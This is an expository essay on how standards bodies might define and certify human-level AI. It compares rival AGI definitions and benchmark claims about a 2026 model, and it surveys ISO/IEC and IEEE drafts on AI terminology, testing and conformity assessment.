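# Defining and Certifying Human-Level AI Through Standards

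## Standards, certification and human-level AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system with broad abilities at or above human level. Companies announce it, contracts refer to it and investors spend money on reaching it, but they have no agreed test for whether a given system has got there. According to ANSI's *What Is the AI Singularity?*, there is not even a universally accepted definition. (ANSI is the American National Standards Institute, which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States.)

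Whether a system counts as AGI can affect contracts, laws, government planning and investment. Agreements between OpenAI and Microsoft have made some commercial rights depend on AGI. A law that placed duties on AGI developers would need a way to identify them. Governments that plan for lost jobs or new security risks have to decide whether an announcement of AGI reflects a change in what machines can do or only a change in how a company uses the word. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, credits the term with steering trillions of dollars in investment. He was writing in September 2026, two weeks after OpenAI released its model Astra and suggested that AGI might have arrived or be close. He notes that the field reached AGI several years ago by some older definitions, while by others current systems still lack essential faculties. ANSI classes today's large language models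 as narrow AI. More testing would not settle these disagreements, because the parties have not agreed on which test results would show that a system is AGI.

Standards bodies deal with this sort of problem in other fields. A standard is a document, agreed by a recognised body, that sets terms, test methods or requirements for repeated use. A standard for AGI would aim to set a human-level threshold, which is the condition a system must meet to count as matching humans. The threshold would be written so that two competent testers who examine the same system reach the same answer.

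### Vocabulary, test method and requirement

Such a threshold would need a vocabulary that defines the terms, a test method that specifies how to measure, and a performance requirement that sets what result is good enough. People tend to treat these as one thing when they ask for "a definition of AGI". The bicycle example shows why they are separate pieces of work.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes safety rules for bicycles under the number ISO 4210. ANSI's *ISO 4210-2:2023* lists nine parts: one on vocabulary, one on requirements and seven on test methods.

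Part 1 of ISO's *Cycles* (2023), the vocabulary, defines a bicycle as a two-wheeled vehicle that moves solely or mainly by the rider's muscle power. It defines braking distance as the distance the bicycle covers between the moment the brake control starts to move and the moment the bicycle comes to rest, but sets no limit on that distance. A bicycle that needs two hundred metres to stop still fits the definition of a bicycle, so nobody could certify its brakes from part 1 alone. A machine can also fit the definition without falling under the safety rules. The vocabulary counts a tandem as a bicycle, but ISO excludes tandems from those rules.

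Part 4 of ISO's *Cycles* (2023) describes how to test a bicycle's brakes. The bicycle, rider and instruments must together weigh 100 kg, or more if the maker allows heavier loads. The track may slope by no more than 0.5%, the wind may not exceed 3 metres per second, and the hand force on the lever may not exceed 180 newtons. The device that records distance must be accurate to within 1%. The rider makes five valid runs in the dry from about 25 km/h, then two practice runs and five valid runs in the wet from about 16 km/h. Because riders also differ in how they pull the lever, ISO calculates the braking distance from the part of each run between 80% of the starting speed and 1 km/h, which removes most of the rider's influence on the result.

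Each of these details removes a reason two honest testers might get different numbers from the same bicycle. A tester of AI systems would have to specify at least as many details, including the tasks, the time allowed, the number of attempts, and the harness (the software around a model during a test, including its tools, memory and prompts).

A tester also needs a pass mark to decide whether a measured stopping distance is good enough. In part 2, ISO (2023) states what a bicycle must have and do, including two independent braking systems, one for each wheel, that meet set levels of performance. According to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a bicycle with foot brakes must stop within 15 feet from 10 miles per hour with a rider of at least 150 pounds. The rule has to fix the speed and weight as well as the distance, because otherwise a maker could pass by testing with a small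 child at walking pace. Definitions, requirements and test procedures each need their own decisions, but they can share a document. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for Bicycles* (2012) puts them in separate sections of a single rule.

Pass marks also change between editions. When ISO revised part 2 in 2023, it changed a minimum value for braking performance, so an unaltered bicycle could pass under one edition and fail under the other. Anyone claiming to have met the standard therefore has to name the edition.

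ISO and its counterpart for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), wrote a standard for AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989, which the European standards bodies adopted as ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023). One of its clauses covers general and narrow AI, but the standard defines terms and concepts for use in other standards and sets no test that a system could pass or fail. ANSI describes AGI as AI that can perform "nearly any intellectual task that a human can perform", which isn't a test either. It doesn't specify which human, how many tasks "nearly any" allows a system to miss, or how well the system must do the rest.

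### Who does the checking

Once a requirement is written, someone has to show that a system meets it. This is called conformity assessment, and ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) classifies it by the assessor's relation to the thing assessed.

In a first-party assessment, the provider checks its own product. ISO/IEC also includes assessments by investors in the product, people who advertise or promote it, and outside consultants who act on the provider's behalf and under its control. An AI developer that hires an external evaluator but keeps control of the work has therefore carried out a first-party assessment, even if the evaluator's name is on the report.

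A second-party assessor has a user's interest in the product. Besides buyers, ISO/IEC includes consumer groups, government purchasing agencies, and regulators that apply consumer protection law in this category. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest. This last condition would exclude many plausible judges of AGI. For example, a cloud company may have invested in a developer and also build its products on the developer's models, and either tie would disqualify it.

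ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. An evaluator that no developer controls could still be biased if its reputation depends on AGI being close or far off.

The words for the resulting statements follow the same division. ISO/IEC calls a provider's statement vouching for its own product a declaration and a third party's statement certification, but has no special word for a buyer's statement. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) argued that self-certification does not exist, and that a firm which has checked only itself can at most declare that it complies.

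American consumer law uses the word more loosely, and manufacturers and importers issue "certificates" for their own goods. Under CPSC's *Rules Requiring a General Certificate of Conformity*, the certificate for a general-use product can rest on the maker's own tests. The CPSC explains that the certificate for a children's product typically rests on tests by an outside laboratory that the commission accepts. In ISO/IEC's terms both documents are declarations, whoever did the testing. A reader who sees the phrase "certified AGI" would need to ask which usage the writer meant.

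### From a written criterion to a certificate

Accreditation, one level above certification, is a third party's formal recognition that a certifier or test laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. With accreditation included, the steps from a criterion to a certificate for an AI system would be roughly as follows.

1. Someone writes the requirement. It need not be a standards committee, since, as ISO points out, regulations and contracts can also contain requirements.
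2. A scheme owner sets out which systems the scheme covers, which requirements apply and how assessors are to check them. The owner can be a government authority, a trade association or a certifier.
3. A laboratory tests the system by the stated method and reports the results.
4. The certifier reviews the evidence and decides whether it shows that the system meets the requirement.
5. If it does, the certifier issues a certificate with a stated scope, for example one version of a model with one set of tools.
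6. The certifier repeats some of the checks from time to time, and suspends or withdraws the certificate if the system no longer meets the requirement.

An accreditation body oversees the laboratory and the certifier. According to ISO, this is usually the national body of the country where the certifier issues the certificate. The Global Accreditation Cooperation is now above the national bodies and has taken over the roles of the IAF and its counterpart for laboratories. ISO has no role in this chain after the first step. It issues no certificates and does not let others use its logo in connection with certification. It also notes that accreditation is not compulsory and that a certifier without it is not necessarily a bad one.

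Accreditation bodies assess whether a certifier works competently and fairly, not whether the requirement it certifies against is sensible. If a committee wrote a poor criterion for human-level AI, an accredited laboratory could test against it correctly and an accredited certifier could issue a valid certificate, but the certificate would still be very weak evidence that the system was human-level AI.

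ISO/IEC allows for inspection, in which an examiner uses professional judgement to decide whether something meets a general requirement. A panel of experts who examined a system and voted on whether it was "generally as capable as a person" might qualify, so the absence of a numerical test does not by itself rule out conformity assessment, though the verdict would depend heavily on who sat on the panel. ISO/IEC also notes that a certificate conveys assurance but does not by itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee. A certificate of AGI would therefore trigger payments or duties only if a contract or a law referred to it, and its drafters would have to specify what happens if the certifier later withdraws the certificate.

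### Capable, safe and well managed

Public discussion of certified AI often confuses three claims: that a system is AGI, that an AGI system is safe, and that a company manages its AI properly. Each claim needs different evidence.

A claim that a system is AGI concerns its capability, so an assessor would compare its performance with that of humans. A claim that it is safe concerns harm, so the assessor would need a list of hazards, a setting in which people use the system and a level of risk that someone had decided to accept. Neither claim supports the other. ISO limited its bicycle standard to safety, and a bicycle that meets it may be slow, heavy and unpleasant to ride. Similarly, an AI system could match people across every kind of office work and still be dangerous to deploy, and a harmless system could fall far short of human ability.

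Certifiers already use a standard to assess whether a company manages its AI properly. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning an organisation's arrangements for governing how it develops and uses AI. An auditor checks the company's governance against these requirements. In *Accelleo becomes one of first in its field to achieve AI certification* (2026), the certifier BSI describes such an audit at a British firm that supplies AI to the defence sector. Certifiers can themselves be accredited for this work. techpartner.news' *A Good Certification Group becomes accredited body for AI management standard* reports on a certifier that obtained accreditation to audit and certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001.

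A certificate of this kind gives customers some assurance that the company has working procedures, but it does not show how capable the company's models are or that any particular model is safe. A firm with a modest customer-service chatbot can earn one. Maven AGI, a company that sells AI for customer service, announced its certification in February 2026 (Maven AGI, 2026). The company correctly stated that the certificate was for its AI management system, but anyone who saw only the headline, with "AGI", "ISO/IEC" and "certification" in it, could easily have thought the certificate was for AGI.

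The word "standard" can also mislead. In October 2025 a group of researchers proposed a quantitative framework for evaluating AGI, and Red Hot Cyber's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025) announced it as the first global standard for measuring AGI. A research paper can supply good material for a standard, but it becomes one only when a recognised body agrees on it, and until then no certifier backs it.

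As of late 2026 there is no sign of any recognised body that certifies a system as AGI, though a private firm may have started a scheme without attracting notice, since almost anyone can own one. The standards that ANSI puts forward as the international basis for responsible AI support the same conclusion. They are ISO/IEC 42001, a guide to risk management, a vocabulary, and a framework for describing systems that use machine learning. ANSI presents only ISO/IEC 42001 as a set of requirements, and those apply to organisations rather than AI systems. Committee drafts on AGI do not change this, because they are not yet agreed requirements.

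Most of what is needed to certify AGI already exists, including laboratories, certifiers and accreditation bodies. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2012) contains rules for bodies that certify products rather than management systems. A certifier would still lack a requirement to certify against, and nobody can write one before deciding whether to measure tasks done, jobs replaced, abilities matched or something else.

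## What a definition counts as reaching human level

Definitions of AGI differ first in their unit of achievement, the thing they count, such as tasks or paid work. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorted published definitions by this unit into five families, plus a position that rejects fixing any unit. Two definitions that both use the term "human-level" can belong to different families, and a system may meet only one of them.

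If a definition of human-level AI counts tasks, a standards committee would next have to list them, and if it counts jobs, the committee would have to specify how to tell when a machine could do one.

### Tasks done

Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI among computer scientists, described it as a machine "able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do". The Google DeepMind paper *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews this description and eight other accounts of AGI or related ideas. It notes that the description does not specify which tasks or which people.

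Definitions that count tasks have practical appeal because, if a system does expert-level work across a wide range of paid cognitive jobs, also requiring "generality" can seem like an unnecessary distinction. But whoever claims that a system has reached human level usually also chooses the tasks. A company could test its model on a hundred tasks, report only the sixty on which it beat people, and truthfully announce that it had outperformed humans on every task in the report. Aguilera Briones considers this the decisive weakness of all definitions that count tasks.

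Counting tasks also sets no minimum for how well a system must do them. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that the language models of the time were already AGI because they could handle a wide range of topics, tasks and languages. Agüera y Arcas still holds that generality and level of ability are separate. According to Musser, he considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models general but barely articulate. Morris and colleagues agreed that generality is essential, but replied that a model that often makes mistakes when it writes code or does mathematics is not yet good enough to count as AGI.

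One remedy is to fix the list of tasks in advance. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, proposed five in 2022: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and converting mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form. He and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage later settled on a set of ten tasks with a pass rule. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), they specified success on at least eight of the ten as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. (AGI Society is a research association with its own conference and journal.)

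A rule of eight out of ten tasks is much closer to something a tester could apply, but critics can still dispute the choice of tasks. The consultancy Forrester objects in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that several of the ten require abilities closer to superintelligence than to human level. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, wrote that a system that fails some of the earlier five tasks may well not be AGI, but that it is unclear whether passing them is enough.

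### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so which tasks count depends on their economic value.

The case for a definition tied to labour is that it measures the consequence of AGI that most people care about, its effect on work. Governments already classify occupations and record wages, so a committee could start with that data.

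Economic value is a poor guide to cognition. An employer may replace a worker with a machine that is worse but far cheaper, and people have many abilities that nobody is paid for. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the iPhone, which can generate billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. The paper makes the same objection to a measure that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered, which defines AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit.

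A tester would also have to decide whether AI must already be doing the work or only be able to do it. A model might be able to do most legal work in a country whose law reserves that work for humans. Morris and colleagues argue that a definition should ask what a system could do, because deployment depends on legal, ethical and social matters that have little to do with its abilities. Forecasters often use a threshold based on ability, such as whether AI could feasibly automate more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025, whatever employers choose to do. Aguilera Briones doubts that anyone could settle that question without deployment. If that doubt is justified, a certifier would have to wait for good evidence until the system had already changed the labour market.

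The Charter's wording also leaves open, among other things, how good the work must be, how much it can cost and how much human supervision is allowed. It is also unclear whether physical work counts. The phrase "economically valuable work" seems to include plumbing and nursing, but Morris and colleagues note that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which suggests that the company reads the phrase more narrowly.

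Seemingly small differences in wording can shift forecasts by decades. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys that put the median arrival of machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers at 2047. The same surveys give full automation of labour even odds only by 2116, 69 years later. People could call either condition "AGI" in conversation.

### Levels of performance and generality

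Morris and colleagues thought a definition of AGI should have levels rather than a single threshold. Their framework, "Levels of AGI", rates a system on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks over which it reaches a given performance. They hoped the levels would make discussions of policy and progress clearer, as SAE International's levels of driving automation had done for self-driving cars.

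| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example (September 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where humans do the work |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
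| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | none |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold | none |

To reach a level as a general system, an AI must show the required performance on most cognitive tasks. "Skilled" means that testers compare it only with people who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its written English against adults who are literate and fluent in English. The system does not need a body, but it needs some ability to manage its own thinking, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a human for help.

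The framework is useful because it can accommodate several rival definitions at once. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim at level 1, Legg's description at level 2 and OpenAI's Charter at level 4. Someone who says AGI arrived in 2023 and someone who says it is still far off may therefore be talking about different levels. Morris and colleagues think level 2, "Competent AGI", best matches what many earlier writers meant by AGI.

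Nobody could certify a system from this table alone. Morris and colleagues say that unambiguous classification will require a standardised benchmark of tasks, and they describe what it should be like but don't supply one. Classification also depends heavily on how "most" is interpreted. Read literally, the word would let a system into level 2 if it matched the median skilled adult on 51% of cognitive tasks and were useless at the rest.

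Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel raised a related objection, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises. The levels grade performance in six steps but classify generality only as narrow or general. Their *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades generality as well, and one of its levels requires an agent to operate successfully across the majority of human cognitive domains. This describes breadth more finely, but someone still has to specify the domains.

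### A profile of cognitive abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". To make this testable, they take their domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built by statistically analyzing more than a century of test results. Most major intelligence tests given to individuals now follow the theory, explicitly or implicitly.

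The definition takes ten domains from this theory and assigns each 10 percentage points. Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities. General knowledge, for instance, consists of common sense, science, social science, history and culture, at two points each. An assessor gives the system tasks adapted from human tests, decides how many points it has earned for each ability, and adds them up. The total is the system's AGI score, which must be 100% for the system to count as AGI.

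The published scores date from October 2025 and cover GPT-4, released in 2023, and GPT-5, released in 2025. They don't cover the best systems from OpenAI or the wider field a year later.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
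| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. Most adults can easily do the memory tasks, such as recalling the gist of a film they saw last weekend or an address someone mentioned earlier in the day. A profile like this, far above human level in some areas and below it in others, is called jagged.

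A claimant under this definition cannot leave out memory just because its model is bad at it, as a company choosing its own tasks could. Psychologists settled the domains long before anyone argued about AGI scores. The profile also reveals workarounds that ordinary use tends to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues point to models that hold whole documents in working memory because they cannot store anything for the long term. This looks like remembering, but it takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

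Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90% on speed and zero on long-term memory storage would earn nine points for speed, yet it is doubtful that a system that retains nothing between sessions is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that a system with an overall score of 90% but no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the score in each domain alongside the total.

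The objection is stronger against the score than against the definition. As long as AGI requires 100%, a system without long-term memory cannot qualify, whatever weight memory has. If a contract or a law set the threshold at, say, 90%, the weights would matter, and the drafters would need a better rule for combining the domain scores.

The bigger difficulty for a certifier is getting the same result twice. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples, but they don't provide a fixed set of questions. They expect different people to issue their own estimates and readers to judge whether the grading was reasonable. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the test, but two honest graders may arrive at different totals. Published figures already vary slightly, with *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) quoting GPT-5's score as 58%. The examples are also specific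 to English, and the tests deliberately leave out physical skill.

Google DeepMind moved towards the same unit in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the basic ones.

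The proposed test has three stages. Assessors would first give the system a broad set of tasks for each of ten faculties, ideally tasks that no developer has seen, and an independent third party would audit the tasks and the results. The assessors would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large sample of adults. Finally, they would calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty and plot the ten results side by side.

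Several people worked on both DeepMind frameworks, including Morris and Legg, and both look at what a system can do and ignore how it does it. But the 2026 framework differs from the 2023 levels in ways that would change a verdict:

- The 2023 levels call for realistic tasks that people value. The 2026 framework uses tasks that isolate one faculty at a time, and leaves realistic trials to separate evaluations before deployment.
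- A system can reach a 2023 level by doing well on most tasks. In the 2026 framework, a system that lags behind humans in even one faculty has not matched the generality of human intelligence.
- The 2023 levels end in a label such as "Competent AGI". The 2026 framework ends in a profile, without naming a point at which the profile becomes AGI.
- The human comparison group also changes, from adults with the relevant skill to a broad sample of adults.

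The 2026 framework is therefore stricter about breadth and less definite about the threshold. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind call their list of faculties a starting point, and they found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Their ten faculties also differ from the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*, so a committee that defined human level by cognitive abilities would still have to choose between the two lists. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total score, while Burnell and colleagues would measure speed across all the faculties rather than treat it as one.

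### Efficiency in learning new skills

The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence, in Aguilera Briones' paraphrase, as how efficiently a system acquires skill on tasks it had no preparation for. He rejects the assumption that intelligence is an amount of performance. He is concerned that a model trained on an enormous amount of text can perform well without having learned how to solve anything new, like a student who gets full marks by memorising the answers to every past paper.

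His ARC-AGI tests apply this idea. Each puzzle requires the solver to work out an unfamiliar rule, and the designers try to make the puzzles easy for humans but hard to solve by memory or computing power alone. When systems beat the first version by using more computing power, the designers built a harder one, ARC-AGI-2.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 95.0% in September 2026, although the 95.0% comes from OpenAI's own table. The best entry in a 2025 competition had reached 24% on a private set of problems. These results come from different kinds of test run, so they do not form a single series, but they show a clear rise. Aguilera Briones used the 24% to conclude that this definition did not support claims that AGI had arrived. That argument is now out of date.

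High scores on the ARC-AGI tests do not settle whether a system has reached human level. In the third version, ARC-AGI-3, the system has to explore unfamiliar environments and discover the goal for itself. AGI Society reports that ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, cautions against treating scores at or near the maximum on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI.

The usual criticism of ARC-AGI is that it may measure a talent for one class of puzzle. Its defenders answer that the puzzles are varied and easy for people, so a failure points to a real gap in the system's abilities. That is a good reason to count a low score as evidence against AGI, but a much weaker reason to count a high score as evidence for it, because a system could master these puzzles and still be slow to learn a trade or a language.

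A standard based on learning efficiency would also have to specify when learning starts. A tester can count only the steps a system takes after it is given a new puzzle, or can include everything that went into training it. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, takes the broader view. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the entire internet, and that it would be more compact than a person and have read far less. A model could learn faster than humans by the first measure and still be very inefficient by the second.

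### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

The five units give different ways to assess the same claim. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

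Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. It was his second such declaration of the year (TechSpot, 2026). In the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents.

Huang offered no definition, and Marcus replied that he had given "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester reports. Huang did say that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026), but none of the five definitions uses the number of chips as a criterion. Nvidia had also invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Neither Brockman's verdict nor Huang's is therefore a third-party assessment, since Brockman speaks for the company that made Astra and Huang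 for one of its investors and suppliers.

What Brockman meant is less clear. The Next Web reports that he used the Charter's definition, which it describes as systems that are generally smarter than humans. That wording differs from the Charter text quoted above and omits its reference to work. AGI Society concluded that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

On 10 September AGI Society compared Astra's published results with the tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed over the years. It lists these scores, which OpenAI reported itself:

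- 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems
- 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use
- 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam
- 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0
- 41.4% on AutomationBench

The comparison relies on earlier GPT models for some of the older proposals, such as Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. AGI Society also distinguishes Astra from a stronger internal OpenAI model, which produced a proposed proof of a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations in the same week. Astra formalised and verified the proof, so the discovery is not evidence about Astra.

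If AGI means doing the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, this evidence does not settle whether AI has reached it. A supporter can cite the mathematics score and a sceptic can cite AutomationBench, and the definition provides no basis for choosing between them. The scores are also hard to compare with human performance, because a score of 72.6% on a computer-use test means little without knowing how ordinary users do on it. The Marcus–Brundage rule, which counts tasks completed out of ten, would be easier to apply, but benchmark percentages cannot be converted into that count.

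It is also unclear whether Astra meets the Charter's definition. Benchmarks of professional work suggest what Astra might be able to do in a job, but they do not show that it outperforms humans at most of the work people are paid for. Axios noted at the launch that it remained to be seen how well the model would handle such tasks in the real world without critical errors. Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it does nothing he could not do himself, but does it faster. That is economically useful, but one expert's experience covers far less than "most economically valuable work".

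The 2023 levels support rating Astra at least level 1, "Emerging AGI", because they placed ChatGPT there and there is no reason to rank Astra lower. Level 2 is closer to what most people mean by AGI, but whether Astra reaches it is again undecided. Someone would have to show that Astra matches the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and the standardised set of tasks needed to show this did not yet exist when the levels were published.

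In the last published result under the cognitive profile, GPT-5 clearly fell short of human level. Hendrycks and colleagues thought in October 2025 that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. Their scores cannot show whether Astra, released eleven months later, still lacks long-term memory. AGI Society says that Astra has not been directly evaluated on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence, so whether it meets this definition is also undecided.

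Huang and Brockman's best evidence is how efficiently Astra learns. ARC Prize, which tested Astra independently, found that it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, though its overall score depended heavily on the harness. This result is human-level for learning to play unfamiliar games, but it doesn't establish whether Astra has general intelligence. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was not there yet, according to The Next Web.

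Some of these gaps would be much easier to close than others. A team of graders could test Astra against the cognitive profile fairly soon, while the Charter's definition might need years of workplace evidence. In the meantime, a certifier would have to refuse to certify a system with "no verdict", since it can only certify what someone has shown. A law meant to trigger safeguards early might instead apply its duties until the developer showed that the system fell short. Whoever writes the threshold therefore has to decide, along with the unit, what should happen when the evidence is inconclusive.

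## What standards bodies have drafted, and who votes on it

The main international committee on AI standards, subcommittee 42 (SC 42), run jointly by ISO and IEC, has already defined AGI. The committee's vocabulary standard, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines a general AI system as one that "addresses a broad range of tasks" with "a satisfactory level of performance", and a narrow AI system as one that focuses on defined tasks to address a specific problem.

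The definition itself doesn't mention humans, but a note adds that people often use AGI in a stronger sense, for systems that can do all the tasks a human can. GPT-6 Astra arguably meets the definition, and so did the better chatbots of 2023 if their users found the results satisfactory. No system comes close to meeting the stronger sense, because human tasks include mending a roof and bathing a child. A contract that used the phrase "AGI as defined in ISO/IEC 22989" would leave the parties to argue about what counts as satisfactory and to whom.

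Clause 5.2 of the standard is titled "From strong and weak AI to general and narrow AI". The older terms come from philosophy, where strong AI means a machine that really has a mind and weak AI means one that only behaves as if it does. General and narrow AI describe the range of tasks a system can do. This distinction suits a standards committee better because testers can count tasks but have no agreed way to detect a mind.

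SC 42 is updating the vocabulary for generative AI. The draft amendment, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), adds terms such as "large language model", "prompt" and "token". National bodies voted on it between 25 August and 17 November 2025, and the European edition is due in March 2027. None of the new definitions changes the entry on AGI, but the draft defines a foundation model in similar terms, as an AI model that people can use for, or readily adapt to, a wide range of tasks in one or more domains. The AGI entry mainly adds the requirement that the system do its tasks satisfactorily.

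The next scheduled opportunity to change the AGI entry is ISO's periodic review of the whole standard in 2027. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records that the committee asked one of its working groups to plan an internal review 18 months before that.

### Describing and testing AI systems

SC 42 is also writing a standard for describing AI systems, ISO/IEC 42102, *Framework for characterizing AI system methods and capabilities*. It offers a set of descriptors so that people describing the same system use the same words for what it does and how it works.

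DIN, the German national standards body, has published the contents list of the draft, *Framework for characterizing AI system methods and capabilities* (2026). The headings divide capabilities into sensing, handling knowledge, controlling action, communicating and "emergent behaviour", which includes planning, creativity and learning. Several of these resemble the cognitive faculties in Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, so a committee that wanted to define human level by abilities could use the draft as a starting list. But no heading refers to levels, pass marks or a comparison with people. The worked example is a humanoid robot that plays football. An engineer could use these descriptors to record that the robot perceives and plans, but the headings suggest no scale for how well it does either.

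In April 2026 Singapore's government proposed a test method, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes as the first international standard for testing generative AI. It focuses on benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. According to W.Media's *Singapore proposes new AI testing standard* (2026), it builds on testing toolkits that Singapore already uses.

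The project is more modest than the announcement suggests. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Puts Forward New International Standard of Testing for Generative AI Systems* lists it as an approved work item for a technical specification, which ISO uses when a subject is not yet mature enough for a full standard. The full title, given in Digital Policy Alert's *International standard on quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems* (2026), also restricts it to systems that take in text and produce text, so a laboratory could not use it to check whether a system operates a computer or a robot arm as well as a person does. Still, it is the most like the bicycle brake test of SC 42's current projects, because it covers how to test and leaves others to set the pass mark.

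Another proposal, numbered 26200, would have SC 42 write a standard for evaluating large language models. ISO/IEC's *Standard Framework for Evaluation, Ethical Use, and Interoperability of Large Language Models* covers test methods and criteria for assessing performance, along with bias, security and risk management. It focuses on open, general-purpose models and excludes proprietary ones, so the standard would not cover Astra. The public project record lists 9 December 2025 as the date voting closed but does not give the result.

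The committee has made more progress on procedure. It set up a joint group with ISO's committee on conformity assessment to write ISO/IEC 42007, a guide for people who design certification schemes for AI systems. ISO (2026) also lists two new proposals, one on how to describe an AI system as an object of conformity assessment and one on how to assess whether a system functions correctly. A certifier of AGI could use all three once someone had written the human-level requirement.

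### Levels at IEEE

IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes standards, has several projects that would grade AI systems. The most promising, judging by its title, is P3514, *Recommended Practice for Levels of Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*, from the AI Levels Working Group. It will define levels of capability and give the benchmarks for assigning a system to one of them. IEEE approved the project in September 2024 and has not yet published a result.

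The public scope of P3514 does not tie any level to human performance. The unpublished draft might, but the scope suggests a different approach, with benchmarks for each typical setting, such as AI in a personal computer, a mobile phone or a robot. A phone assistant and a robot could then hold the same level based on different tests, which would help someone buying a phone more than someone trying to determine whether a system is generally as capable as a person. The document will also be a recommended practice, which in IEEE's terminology means that it will contain recommendations rather than the mandatory requirements of a standard.

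IEEE's P3426, the *Standard for Defining and Measuring the Capabilities of AI Foundation Models*, comes closer to a human comparison. It covers perception, cognition and learning, and its drafters are to take inspiration from human IQ tests. An IQ score shows where a person stands among other people, so a test that followed the same principle would need results from a human sample. The scope describes comparing models with each other, which can be done without human results, and doesn't require a human sample.

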